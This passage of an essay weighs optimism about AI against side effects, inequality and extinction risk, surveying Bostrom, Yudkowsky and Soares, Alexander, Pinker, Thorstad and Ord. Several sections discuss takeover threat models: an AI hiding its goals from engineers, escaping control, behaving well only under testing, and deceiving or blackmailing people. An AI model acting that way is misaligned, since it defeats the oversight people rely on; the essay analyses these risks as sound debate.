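In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Nielsen (2024) observes that deeper understanding gives people more power both to improve the world and to damage it. His later essay *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) opens with Castle Bravo, an American test of a thermonuclear bomb in 1954. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would hardly react. The fallout killed an uncertain number of people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. Better physics would have prevented the surprise, as the repair argument says, but physics had also made it possible to build the bomb, which would have been a 6-megaton weapon even if the designers had been right.

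The argument most needs evidence for its step from discovering a fix to putting it to use, because its conclusion depends on how long the whole repair takes. Suppose one serious problem appears each year and takes 40 years to repair. Multiplying the yearly rate by the repair time gives about 40 unsolved problems at any time. Now suppose AI speeds up both research and the arrival of new problems tenfold. If the 40 years were all research, repairs would take 4 years, and there would still be about 40 unsolved problems. But if only half of that time was research and the rest was spent passing laws, replacing equipment and persuading people, repairs would take 2 + 20 = 22 years, and there would be about 220 unsolved problems.

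An optimist can reply that a superintelligence would design things more carefully. If it avoided nine in ten of the problems it would otherwise cause, only one would appear each year, as before, and the total would fall to about 22. The argument could therefore succeed, but only if AI cuts repair time by a larger factor than it increases the rate of new problems. Whether it does has to be checked against what AI actually does. Kelly, however, expects the gap between using a technology and understanding its effects to remain "even when we speed up".

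### Who gets the gains

Even a large and growing surplus can go to very few people. If 100 people each earn $100 and their total income grows by 1% a year, their average income will be 49% higher after 40 years. Yet 90 of them could then be earning $90 each, 10% less than at the start, while the other ten earn about $679 each. The ten could make up everyone else's losses and still be several times richer than before, but growth alone doesn't ensure that they will.

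In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that this happens often. They criticise the "productivity bandwagon", their name for the belief that wages rise automatically when workers become more productive. Employers decide whether to hire based on how much one more worker would add, and a machine can raise average output per worker without raising that amount. If a factory replaces half of its 100 workers with machines without changing its total output, output per worker doubles, but the owner has no more reason than before to hire a fifty-first worker.

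The cotton gin, a machine for separating cotton fibre from seeds, is among their grimmest examples. It came into use in the 1790s, and American cotton output grew more than twentyfold in that decade. The enslaved people who picked the cotton got none of the gain. Over the following decades, planters forced about a million of them to move to the Deep South, where the work was often harsher. The gin was a great success by the usual economic measures, but it made those people's lives worse.

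British workers eventually did better. Acemoglu and Johnson think wages caught up after about 1840 partly because new industries such as the railways created new kinds of work, and partly because workers gained unions and votes. This supports the optimists, since it shows that people can repair a bad distribution of the gains. But the repair took so long that anyone who spent a working life in Manchester between 1800 and 1840 missed most of the benefit.

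Advanced AI could also remove the reasons wages caught up. Jones notes that earlier machines took over physical work and a few narrow mental tasks, which made human intelligence more valuable. If machines could do every task for no more than a human worker costs, employers would have little reason to bargain with workers, and most people's incomes would depend on what they owned or what the government gave them. Jones, who has since taken leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic, treats the effect on inequality as an open question.

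In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, the economist Smith (2026) denies that the benefits of AI go only to oligarchs. He cites research that found large gains for shoppers from online commerce and for households from good internet access. This is a good reply to anyone who looks only at wages, because people can benefit from a technology without working in it or owning any of it. It is a weaker reply to someone who has lost a job, because free advice from a chatbot does not replace lost income.

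Few optimists who have thought about how AI's benefits will be distributed expect them to spread widely on their own. Amodei expects AI to speed up growth in poor countries but says that reducing inequality will take deliberate effort. An essay by Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas, published by Google DeepMind's DeepMind Institute, evaluates eleven policies for managing the economic disruption from AI. If such policies are necessary, the claim that AI will make most people better off is partly a forecast about politics, and progress in AI research is weak evidence for it.

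### What is left to do

Suppose the repairs work and everyone shares in the benefits. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what people would do in a "solved world", where technology is about as advanced as it can be and politics has gone well too.

Bostrom thinks losing paid work would be easier to cope with than losing almost all need for human effort. People without jobs could still exercise, study and bring up their children. But in a solved world, a pill could replace the exercise, a device could put the knowledge straight into someone's brain, and a robot might be a more patient parent.

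Bostrom thinks much of value would remain. People could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but the goal is to get it there with clubs, and no machine can do that for the golfer. Other purposes would survive because they involve particular people. If a friend wants *you* to remember her birthday, a robot cannot do it for you. He thinks such lives could be extremely good, though urgent purposes, such as saving someone from a disease, would be scarce.

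This worry applies fully only if the repair argument succeeds almost completely. Deutsch's optimism seems to avoid it, because he thinks problems will never run out. But even with plenty of problems left, people might have nothing useful to do about them if machines were better at solving every one. Amodei answers that most people are not the best in the world at anything and that this doesn't bother them much. He finds it harder to say how people would earn a living.

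The journalist Kelsey Piper raises a version of the worry that does not require a solved world. Her 2026 essay *What happens if we build it and nobody dies?* considers a future in which AI goes well and makes the world very rich. In a passage quoted by Hanania (2026), in *Humans Were Never in Control*, she writes that futurists envision GDP rising a hundredfold or even a thousandfold, but a world without much "that most of us can look forward to". She thinks AI that powerful ought to let us build a world people are eager to live in, not one they are resigned to.

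Hanania objects to Piper's essay in a reply subtitled "Stop demanding the impossible". He argues that nobody voted for the industrial revolution or decided in advance where it should lead, and that if humanity has never steered its future, it loses nothing new when AI takes it somewhere nobody chose.

That is a good answer to someone who wants humanity to agree on a destination before going any further, but a weaker one to Piper, who is asking for a better result. People have often got better results without controlling the whole course of events. British workers won shorter hours, sewers and the vote without having chosen industrialisation, although some people told them in 1835 that they were demanding the impossible.

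Piper may also be underrating relief. Amodei's forecast gives a parent whose child has a genetic disease a great deal to look forward to, even if AI leaves that parent without a career. But relief fades. Few people today feel grateful that they don't have smallpox, and their grandchildren probably won't feel grateful for the end of cancer either. So Amodei could be right that AI will remove terrible things from people's lives, even if Piper is right that it won't give them much to do.

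A hundredfold increase in GDP would also take time. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, report that Amodei thinks AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. They consider 4–5%, which would already be massive, a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. At Amodei's rates, a hundredfold increase would take 33 to 48 years, within the lifetimes of most people now alive. At 4–5%, it would take 94 to 117 years, giving people several generations to work out how to use the added wealth.

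### What optimists must concede and what they can keep

Optimists have to give up strict utopia. Kelly and Deutsch do so willingly, since both expect new problems as long as people keep inventing things. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, the philosopher Cave (2026) keeps the word but proposes a "pragmatic utopianism" of humility and hope, informed by the turmoil of the twentieth century. The repair argument does not support forecasters who promise an end to all want and disease. Even if every step is true, it shows only that problems will be solved faster than they appear, which leaves some unsolved at any given moment.

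Optimists can still hope for a far better world. If income per person grew twentyfold again and side effects cancelled half of the result, people would still be ten times as well off by that measure. Most parents in 1750 would have accepted antibiotic resistance and traffic jams in return for seeing nearly all their children grow up. To defend this hope, optimists need to show that the gains will reach most people and that repairs will roughly keep up with the side effects.

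The optimist also needs the damage to be repairable. Kelly's century of progress is the product of a hundred yearly factors, each about 1.01. If one factor is 0.9, the product is still about 2.4, but if one is zero, the product is zero whatever the other 99 are.

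## The reply that past technologies understate the danger

Some people who expect a sudden break are much more pessimistic than Newitz. They agree that superintelligence won't bring utopia by default, but they think penicillin and leaded petrol are far too comforting as comparisons. Billions of people were still alive to notice the damage from those technologies and do something about it, which might not be true after an AI disaster.

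Unlike the side-effects argument, this reply cannot rest on historical precedent alone. Humanity has survived every transformative technology so far, so if advanced AI is like the others, we will survive it too. Anyone who expects extinction must therefore explain either why AI is different or why the historical record is misleading, and people have tried both.

### Failures that leave nobody to repair them

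Much of the harm from past technologies was irreversible for its victims. Most children who lost cognitive ability from breathing lead never got it back. But other people learned from what had happened to them and eventually took the lead out of petrol.

Yudkowsky, once a proponent of the singularity, now thinks this way of learning will fail. He makes the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Argument's review of the book, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, identifies three stated premises: a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost certainly want something that destroyed us as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this would fail. The AI could kill us without hating anyone, perhaps by using the oxygen in the atmosphere for something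 else or releasing too much waste heat.

Yudkowsky and Soares separate the time before an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone from the time after. Engineers have to do all their testing before that point, and their methods must then work on the first try, on a system unlike any they tested. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. A lost probe costs only money, though, and the designers of the next one can learn from what went wrong.

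People are more likely to control a dangerous technology if they can try more than once. For example, if each attempt has a 50% chance of success, people who can try four times instead of once have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

The reviewer accepts that a superintelligence could kill us, and compares human plans to contain one to five-year-olds plotting to steal biscuits from their parents. But the reviewer objects that the book depends on two other premises that it barely defends. The first is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly without also giving it long-term goals. The second is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. The reviewer notes that AI systems have already tried to deceive and blackmail people, and that researchers learned a good deal from these cases. The reviewer thinks the weakest part of the book is the idea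 that a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight.

If AI improves steadily, many survivable failures will probably come before the first one that could kill everyone. People would learn less from these failures, however, if an AI could tell when they were testing it, because a system that behaved well only while it was weak would pass every test. Gradual progress would help, but it would not guarantee a useful warning.

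Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by a sceptic about AI doom, begins with an earlier danger of this kind. In 1945, physicists asked whether the first atomic test could ignite the atmosphere by making nitrogen nuclei fuse. They couldn't find out by trying it, so they did the calculation, found a satisfactory margin of safety and went ahead. They were right, and had grounds for confidence because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Even so, nine years later the designers of Castle Bravo badly misjudged how lithium would react. Nobody has a comparable theory of what goals a superintelligence would have, so its builders could not calculate a margin of safety this way.

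### Staking everything on one bet

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepts most of what optimists believe about past technology. In *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he calls technology "a great bet". He thinks a world that invents petrol, refrigerants and medicines, and is sometimes harmed by them, is vastly better than one that never tries. He also thinks opponents of nuclear power and new housing did a lot of damage by trying to prevent harm. But he adds that "you never bet everything you've got on a bet, even when it's great", and that pursuing a technology that could destroy the world is betting everything.

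The title refers to the Kelly criterion, a betting formula that the physicist John Kelly published in 1956. (He has no connection with Kevin Kelly, the writer who expects a small surplus of good each year.) The criterion gives the fraction of your money to stake on a favourable bet that you can repeat many times:

*f* = *p* − *q*/*b*

Here *p* is the chance of winning, *q* is the chance of losing, and *b* is the profit on each dollar staked if you win. A win multiplies your money by 1 + *bf* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Since the effects of repeated bets multiply, you get the fastest long-run growth by maximising the average logarithm, *p* ln(1 + *bf*) + *q* ln(1 − *f*). You get the formula by setting the derivative to zero.

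Suppose you have a 90% chance of winning an even bet, which doubles your stake if you win. Under the Kelly criterion, you would stake 0.9 − 0.1/1, or 80%, of your money each time. If you start with $100 and win nine bets out of ten, you end with about $3,970. If you stake everything each time, you have a 35% chance of winning all ten bets and ending with $102,400, and a 65% chance of ending with nothing. Staking everything gives a higher average after ten bets, about $35,700 against $14,100, but that average comes entirely from the 35% of cases in which you win every bet.

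Some readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that the criterion maximises expected utility only for someone whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. For someone who values every extra dollar equally, staking everything is best. Another reader replied that the criterion has an advantage that doesn't depend on utility. If one gambler follows it and another always stakes some different fraction, the chance that the first is ahead approaches 100% as the bets go on. So the choice is partly between the best average and the best likely result. When losing means extinction, it is hard to see why a high average should satisfy people.

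A more damaging objection is that AI research is a series of bets, of which a chess program was one and ChatGPT another. The Kelly criterion allows people to make many small bets and raise the stakes if they keep winning. This leads back to the dispute over Yudkowsky and Soares. Under the criterion, people should go ahead carefully if they can build superintelligence in steps that they would survive getting wrong, and refuse only if some step puts everything at stake.

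Even then, the criterion is too strict to follow literally. It rules out staking everything unless winning is certain, even if the chance of disaster is one in a trillion. It would have ruled out the 1945 atomic test, and perhaps quite a few physics experiments since. It also assumes you can keep your money safe by not betting. But as several readers said, refusing AI is a gamble too, because something else might destroy civilisation while we wait.

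Suppose that without superintelligence, humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction each century, and that a well-behaved superintelligence would cut this to 0.1%. Without superintelligence, humanity's chance of surviving ten centuries is about 90%. Building it at a one-off extinction risk of 20% would lower that chance to 79%, while building it at a risk of 5% would raise it to 94%. If a century of safety research would reduce the one-off risk from 20% to 5%, doing the research before building would give a 93% chance of survival, much better than building at once and a little better than never building.

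Alexander's argument supports delay better than permanent refusal, provided that waiting makes superintelligence safer and nobody else builds it in the meantime. But during a delay, people would keep dying of diseases that AI might have cured, and survival odds don't include those deaths.

### Bostrom's urn

Alexander treats AI as an unusual bet. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, argues that any civilisation that keeps inventing things may face a similar one. He imagines inventions as balls drawn from an urn. Most of the balls people have drawn so far are white (beneficial) or shades of grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided black balls mainly through luck, and we cannot uninvent a technology once we have it.

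Nuclear weapons might have been far more dangerous. They turned out to require uranium or plutonium that is very hard to make, but nobody could have known this before doing the physics. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be thousands of such people.

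The hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve its global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A black ball could give individuals the means of mass destruction, but it could also give an advantage to the state that strikes first, or give millions of people an incentive to do a little damage each, like the $10 device in the earlier example. It could also contain a hidden danger, as the atomic test would have if the physicists had been wrong about nitrogen.

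Bostrom defines "devastation" as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Even the minimum would be far worse than anything in modern history, but it would leave most people alive. Humanity might therefore survive a first failure even in a vulnerable world.

Laplace's rule, which made Newitz's case look fairly strong, also shows why a clean record offers limited comfort. A risk that is small for each invention can be large for a civilisation that keeps inventing. Suppose people have drawn 100 balls and none was black. Under the rule, the chance that the next one is black is 1/102, or about 1%, but the chance that the next hundred are all safe is only 101/201, or about 50%. The 50% is only an illustration, because the rule starts by treating every proportion of black balls as equally likely, which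 is surely too pessimistic.

The urn analogy is misleading in one way, because inventions affect each other. A cheap vaccine makes an engineered virus less dangerous, so the order in which people invent things matters, and Bostrom recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down harmful ones. His more drastic remedies are much stronger global government and preventive policing. At the extreme, everyone would wear a device that constantly recorded what they were doing. He is aware that this could go horribly wrong. A government with that much power might be impossible to remove, so the remedy could itself cause irreversible harm. Bostrom claims only that nobody can confidently rule out the hypothesis, not that it is true.

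### Do survivors see a misleading history?

The record of past technologies may look safe only because nobody would have survived to write a worse one. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) develop this idea in *Anthropic Shadow* for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions. They argue that estimates of how often such disasters happen will be too low if they are based on the record of past ones, because no species can find its own extinction in its past.

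Imagine a disaster that strikes half of 1,000 planets with life like ours and kills everyone on 90% of the planets it strikes. It misses 500 planets, and 50 survive it. Of the 550 planets where anyone is left to study history, only 9% show signs of the disaster, though it struck 50% of the original 1,000.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that this biases our estimates, because our survival is evidence too. A planet has a 100% chance of having both survivors and a clean record in a safe universe, where the disaster never happens, and a 50% chance in a dangerous one like the example. Finding ourselves alive with a clean record therefore favours the safe universe by two to one. The clean record looks almost worthless as evidence only if we take our survival for granted and count just the planets that still have historians. Of those planets, 100%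 have a clean record in the safe universe and 91% in the dangerous one.

Thomas's argument seems stronger to me, in that most people would reason his way in ordinary life. Someone who has eaten the same wild mushroom every autumn for thirty years has some evidence that it isn't deadly, even though she could never have observed her own death. But philosophers disagree about how to treat one's own existence as evidence, so the question remains open.

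Survivorship bias matters little to the side-effects argument. It hides only disasters that would have killed everyone, and few past technologies could have caused one; penicillin, for example, couldn't have. Even a nuclear war would probably have left survivors, so the bias doesn't explain why there hasn't been one since 1945. But because the record contains hardly any technologies that could have caused extinction, we can learn little from it about how people manage them.

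### Pinker's answer

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks such arguments are too far removed from how technology works. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he described AI as a technology like any other, which engineers develop in small steps, test before use and keep adjusting. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that arguments for an AI threat had become detached from the history of technology and made "one dubious assumption after another".

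In September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that debates are a spectator sport, and called most doom scenarios "preposterous". Alexander replied at length in October, and Pinker answered in November.

Pinker mainly criticizes *AI 2027*, a forecast published in 2025 that Alexander helped to write. In one of its endings, a superintelligence cures most diseases, ends poverty and waits until people believe they have made it safe. It then spreads its factories around the world, finds humans in the way and kills them with biological weapons and drones. Pinker (2026) notes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. The scenario is hard to test while it unfolds, because years of AI-made abundance would fit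 both this forecast and Amodei's.

Pinker counts the steps. According to *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (2026), an abridged Chinese translation of his November essay, extinction would require an AI that:

1. can invent weapons of this kind
2. forms the goal, or a subgoal, of killing everyone
3. hides this from its engineers and escapes their control
4. gets the physical means to kill more than eight billion people, including those on islands and in submarines
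5. defeats resistance from governments, armies and other AI systems
6. carries out the whole plan without a serious mistake

For all six to happen with a probability of 30%, each would need a probability of about 82%, since 0.82⁶ ≈ 0.30.

This is a good way to test a frightening story with arithmetic, but the steps are not independent. An AI clever enough to invent such weapons would also be better than most at hiding its plans and defeating resistance. If the first two steps each had a 60% chance and the other four, given those, each had a 95% chance, the chance of all six would still be 29%. There may also be many opportunities for things to go wrong. If twenty AI systems each had an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, the chance that at least one did so would be 33%. The list also describes deliberate killing, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction as a side effect, which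 would not require the goal in step 2. Still, anyone who believes in a 30% risk should be able to say which steps they think are likely and why.

Pinker also objects to treating intelligence as a quantity that can keep growing. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just short of human level. He notes that the models best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. He also reminds Pinker of some poor predictions, including his doubt in 2022 that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. An unreleased OpenAI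 model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Alexander is right about how far AI would improve. That supports the claim that the break from past technologies will be vast, but it doesn't show that the break will be fatal. Even a brilliant weapons designer might need to run many experiments, which other people might notice.

Pinker also disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about motives. His interview with Shermer (2026), *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, includes the question of whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. Pinker has long argued that it doesn't, because being good at reaching goals is different from having any particular goal. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree with that and still worry, since an AI whose only goal was to finish some large task might take power because power would help. Pinker's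 distinction defeats the claim that an intelligent machine must desire power for its own sake, but it doesn't rule out a machine that displaces people to complete a task.

Pinker accepts that AI could do serious harm and supports work to prevent it. He separates AI safety from AI doom partly because he thinks talk of extinction makes people fatalistic and distracts them from dangers they can already identify, such as cyberattacks, biological threats and AI agents that get out of control. This may be true of some people, but it is not obviously true of those who talk about doom the most. Yudkowsky and Soares responded to their own forecast by campaigning for a worldwide ban. Many precautions, such as testing and monitoring models, would help against both a cyberattack and a catastrophe.

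### What the two sides share

Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire written in Rand's voice, finds that Alexander and Pinker agree on nearly everything that matters, since both think AI is dangerous and want to regulate it, and neither wants to ban it. This summary is almost right, but Robbins also reports that Alexander sees only two futures, one in which AI safety research succeeds and one in which minds smarter than ours are permanently banned. Alexander therefore treats a ban as the fallback if the research fails.

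Alexander fears powerful AI and Pinker is calm about it, but both agree with Newitz that technology has done a great deal of good, that powerful AI would cause new problems, and that nobody should count on utopia. Bloggers are not the only people who worry about this. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without ties to a company. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The survey can't show that they are right, but it does show that informed people take the possibility seriously.

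The size of the risk affects whether waiting is worthwhile. In the earlier example, waiting a century made sense because it cut a 20% risk to 5% while adding a 1% risk from other causes. If the risk from superintelligence were only 0.1% to begin with, waiting would add more risk than it could remove, and it would make more sense to build AI carefully and fix each problem as it came up. Pinker's approach depends on people having the chance to fix problems this way, which depends largely on how quickly AI goes from being unable to kill everyone to being able to.

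## Will the break be sudden?

The faster a change happens, the less time people have to notice harm and correct it. Suppose engineers need two years to find and fix a fault in an AI system. In that time, two more generations of AI may inherit the fault if engineers build one a year, or 24 if they build one a month.

If AI spreads about as slowly as electricity did, past technologies are a fair comparison, and critics can be reasonably confident that serious problems will follow. But people would also have decades to deal with those problems, which leaves room for a loose utopia. If AI leaps ahead within a year or two, history is a poorer guide, but any problem that appears will be harder to fix in time. The fear that humanity will get only one try at controlling a superintelligence depends on something close to such a leap.

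AI's abilities could improve suddenly while hospitals, factories and governments continued to change slowly. Some sceptics doubt that AI will improve suddenly, while others doubt only that society would keep up. Recent evidence has weakened doubts about sudden improvement in AI much more than doubts about society keeping up.

### Thorstad's five reasons

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against a leap in ability in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but denies that it would then improve itself so quickly that it soon became hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people.

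Growth has to be both fast and long-lasting to do that. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Fast growth also often slows down. Thorstad gives the example of a 1960 model by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, in which the world's population would become infinite in 2026 if it kept growing as it had. Population growth slowed instead, and the world has a little over eight billion people.

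Thorstad first argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence, so it isn't enough to show that one is possible or that a few considerations favour it. This is a fair demand, but he was judging the evidence available at the time, and people have since begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research.

He then argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. For every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't make the remaining ideas easier to find. But chips still improved at a steady rate during those decades because companies put far more money and people into the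 work. AI systems that do research are easy to copy, so their numbers might also grow fast enough to make up for harder problems.

Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If engineers can't speed up a step that takes a tenth of a program's running time, the program can never run more than ten times as fast. Likewise, if people must still do a tenth of the work of research at the old speed, progress can be at most ten times as fast, however good the AI becomes. That limit would prevent an explosion, but ten years of progress in one year would still feel rather sudden.

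The fourth reason is physical. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing in more produces dangerous heat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. AI may find ways around some of these limits, but Thorstad expects progress to slow in the meantime.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains.

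The chess result depends partly on the scale. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Elo ratings are logarithmic, with a lead of 400 points meaning odds of ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises in a straight line, while its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade. The same progress can therefore be described as linear or exponential. This doesn't answer Thorstad on weather forecasting, which has no Elo rating. The choice of scale is also a problem for predictions of an AI a thousand times more intelligent than a human, since there is no agreed unit of intelligence.

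### What Chalmers and Bostrom left unproved

Thorstad thinks the two leading philosophical defences of an intelligence explosion fail to meet his standard of evidence. David Chalmers argued in 2010 that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, each AI could improve on itself by at least as much as its predecessor did. Chalmers supported his claim about design ability with the example of Alan Turing, whose fairly small advantage in intelligence over an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important.

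Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest ideas were still available, so it can't show that the pattern would last through many rounds of self-improvement. Turing was also not obviously more intelligent than all of his contemporaries who designed no computers, only better at design, which is a different ability.

Bostrom's argument, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, has more parts. He divides the effort that goes into improving an AI, which he calls optimisation power, by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance:

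rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

An intelligence explosion follows if the effort put into improving AI rises while the difficulty of improving it stays low. Bostrom suggests that difficulty might stay low because an AI could, for example, read the whole Library of Congress, run on more computers, or benefit from one brilliant programming idea. Thorstad replies that humanity already has the Library of Congress, which has brought only limited progress. More computers would help, but they haven't produced an explosion yet. A brilliant idea might cause one, but Bostrom gives no evidence that such an idea exists.

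Bostrom also appeals to Moore's law. Suppose AI has doubled in capability every 18 months under constant human effort. Improvement must then have become easier as AI got better, with recalcitrance falling as 1/*I*, where *I* is the AI's intelligence. If AI then supplies the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence, the rate of improvement becomes proportional to *I* × *I*, and growth explodes. But human effort grew enormously just to keep chips improving at the same rate, so the history of chips suggests that recalcitrance has been rising.

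Thorstad's criticisms of both arguments seem right. They leave the explosion unproved but don't show that it won't happen, and he doesn't say that it is physically impossible.

### Exponentials that turn into S-curves

Other sceptics claim more. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that nothing grows exponentially for ever, and that any process that seems to is in the early part of an S-curve:

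*X*(*t*) = *M* / (1 + e^(−*α*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *X* is the quantity that grows, *M* is its ceiling, *t*₀ is the time when *X* reaches half the ceiling, and *α* sets how steeply *X* rises. Early on, the curve is almost identical to an exponential. By the time *X* reaches 13% of the ceiling, the exponential is about 15% too high, and the difference soon becomes obvious.

Modis, a physicist and forecaster, thinks a trend starts to matter to society when it reaches roughly 7 to 13% of its ceiling. From there it could grow at most about fourteenfold, too little for a singularity. But some trends matter much earlier. By 1989, computers had already changed many offices, when a leading chip had about 1.2 million transistors, roughly 0.001% of the number in the best chip of 2022.

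Modis's forecasts show how hard it is to tell in advance where growth will stop. He wrote that internet use had already levelled off at 72% of the population in the United States, would not rise much above 67% in the European Union, and would grow from 18% to 33% in the rest of the world over ten years. More than nine in ten Americans now use the internet, but this doesn't refute Modis, because he had allowed for a new phase of growth after about a decade. His forecast for the rest of the world, however, was far too low. By 2022 about two-thirds of the world's population was online, according to the International Telecommunication Union.

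He also expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than eightfold before levelling off. Intel's largest processor of 2012 had about 3 billion, which would put the ceiling below 25 billion. The 2022 chip with 114 billion joins two pieces of silicon, but even one piece has more than twice that ceiling.

In a reply published with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil says that when one technology's S-curve flattens, another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. The number of internet users had to level off eventually because the number of people is limited. But he thinks the right measure of computing is calculations per second per dollar, which had grown for over a century without slowing. Software had improved too. A planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Better algorithms made the solution 43,000 times faster, and faster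 processors made it another 1,000 times faster.

Modis answers that a series of S-curves is part of a bigger S-curve, which must also flatten. Kurzweil agrees that physics sets a limit, but he puts it trillions of times higher than present computing. They disagree about the height of the ceiling, and an S-curve fitted to early data gives very little information about that height. In Modis's own work on population, for example, his curve for the years since 1900 flattens this century, while his curve for the last two thousand years heads for a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, give or take 75%.

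Kevin Kelly objects to the idea of a special date. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, which he wrote in 2006 and recently reposted because he still believes it, he points out that an exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, so it seems to shoot upwards at the end wherever you stop drawing it. Someone who drew the chart in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was about to happen. Kelly also doubts that being clever enough to imagine a better mind makes us clever enough to build one. A chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant, but it can't make anything more intelligent than itself.

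Kurzweil replied that chimpanzees lack the hands for technology, while humans have already begun to model parts of their own brains. Kelly had also cited a chart in which the writer Kevin Drum extended a straight line, but Kurzweil called the extension invalid because both axes were logarithmic. Extending a straight line can give a sensible forecast only if the time axis is linear. Kurzweil did agree that exponential growth is smooth. Kelly is right that an exponential has no special date, but some faster kinds of growth do have one.

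### When growth reaches infinity

Ord studies these faster kinds. Let *A* be an AI's capability and d*A*/d*t* the rate at which it grows. Economists often use the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *kAʳ*

where *k* is a constant and *r* measures how strongly better AI speeds up the next improvement. If *r* is 0, capability grows in a straight line. If *r* is 1, it grows exponentially and every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is greater than 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and capability reaches infinity on a definite date. For example, if *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the next takes half a year and the one after that a quarter. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2, infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

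It would be easy to conclude that anything faster than an exponential must reach infinity. Ord gives a counterexample:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA* log *A*

Here the logarithm of *A* grows exponentially, so *A* grows as the exponential of an exponential. It eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential, but it is finite at every date. In the table, each kind of growth starts at *A* = 2, with *k* set so that the first doubling takes one year.

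| Growth | 3 doublings | 7 doublings | 1,023 doublings | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d*A*/d*t* = *kA* | 3 years | 7 years | 1,023 years | Never |
| d*A*/d*t* = *kA* log *A* | 2 years | 3 years | 10 years | Never |
| d*A*/d*t* = *kA*² | 1.75 years | 1.98 years | Just under 2 years | At 2 years |

Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred the *A* log *A* equation because he thought infinite knowledge in a finite world made no sense.

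The equations also help to evaluate Thorstad's point about fishing. In one common model, *A* is the efficiency of AI researchers, so doubling it lets the same computers run twice as many of them. The exponent is then *r* = 1 + λ − β, where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find and λ measures how much progress extra researchers add, given that they may duplicate each other's work. Growth explodes only if λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.7, for example, growth explodes when β is 0.5 (*r* = 1.2) but not when β is 0.9 (*r* = 0.8). So Thorstad is right that harder ideas can prevent an explosion, but whether they do depends on λ and β, which are difficult to measure.

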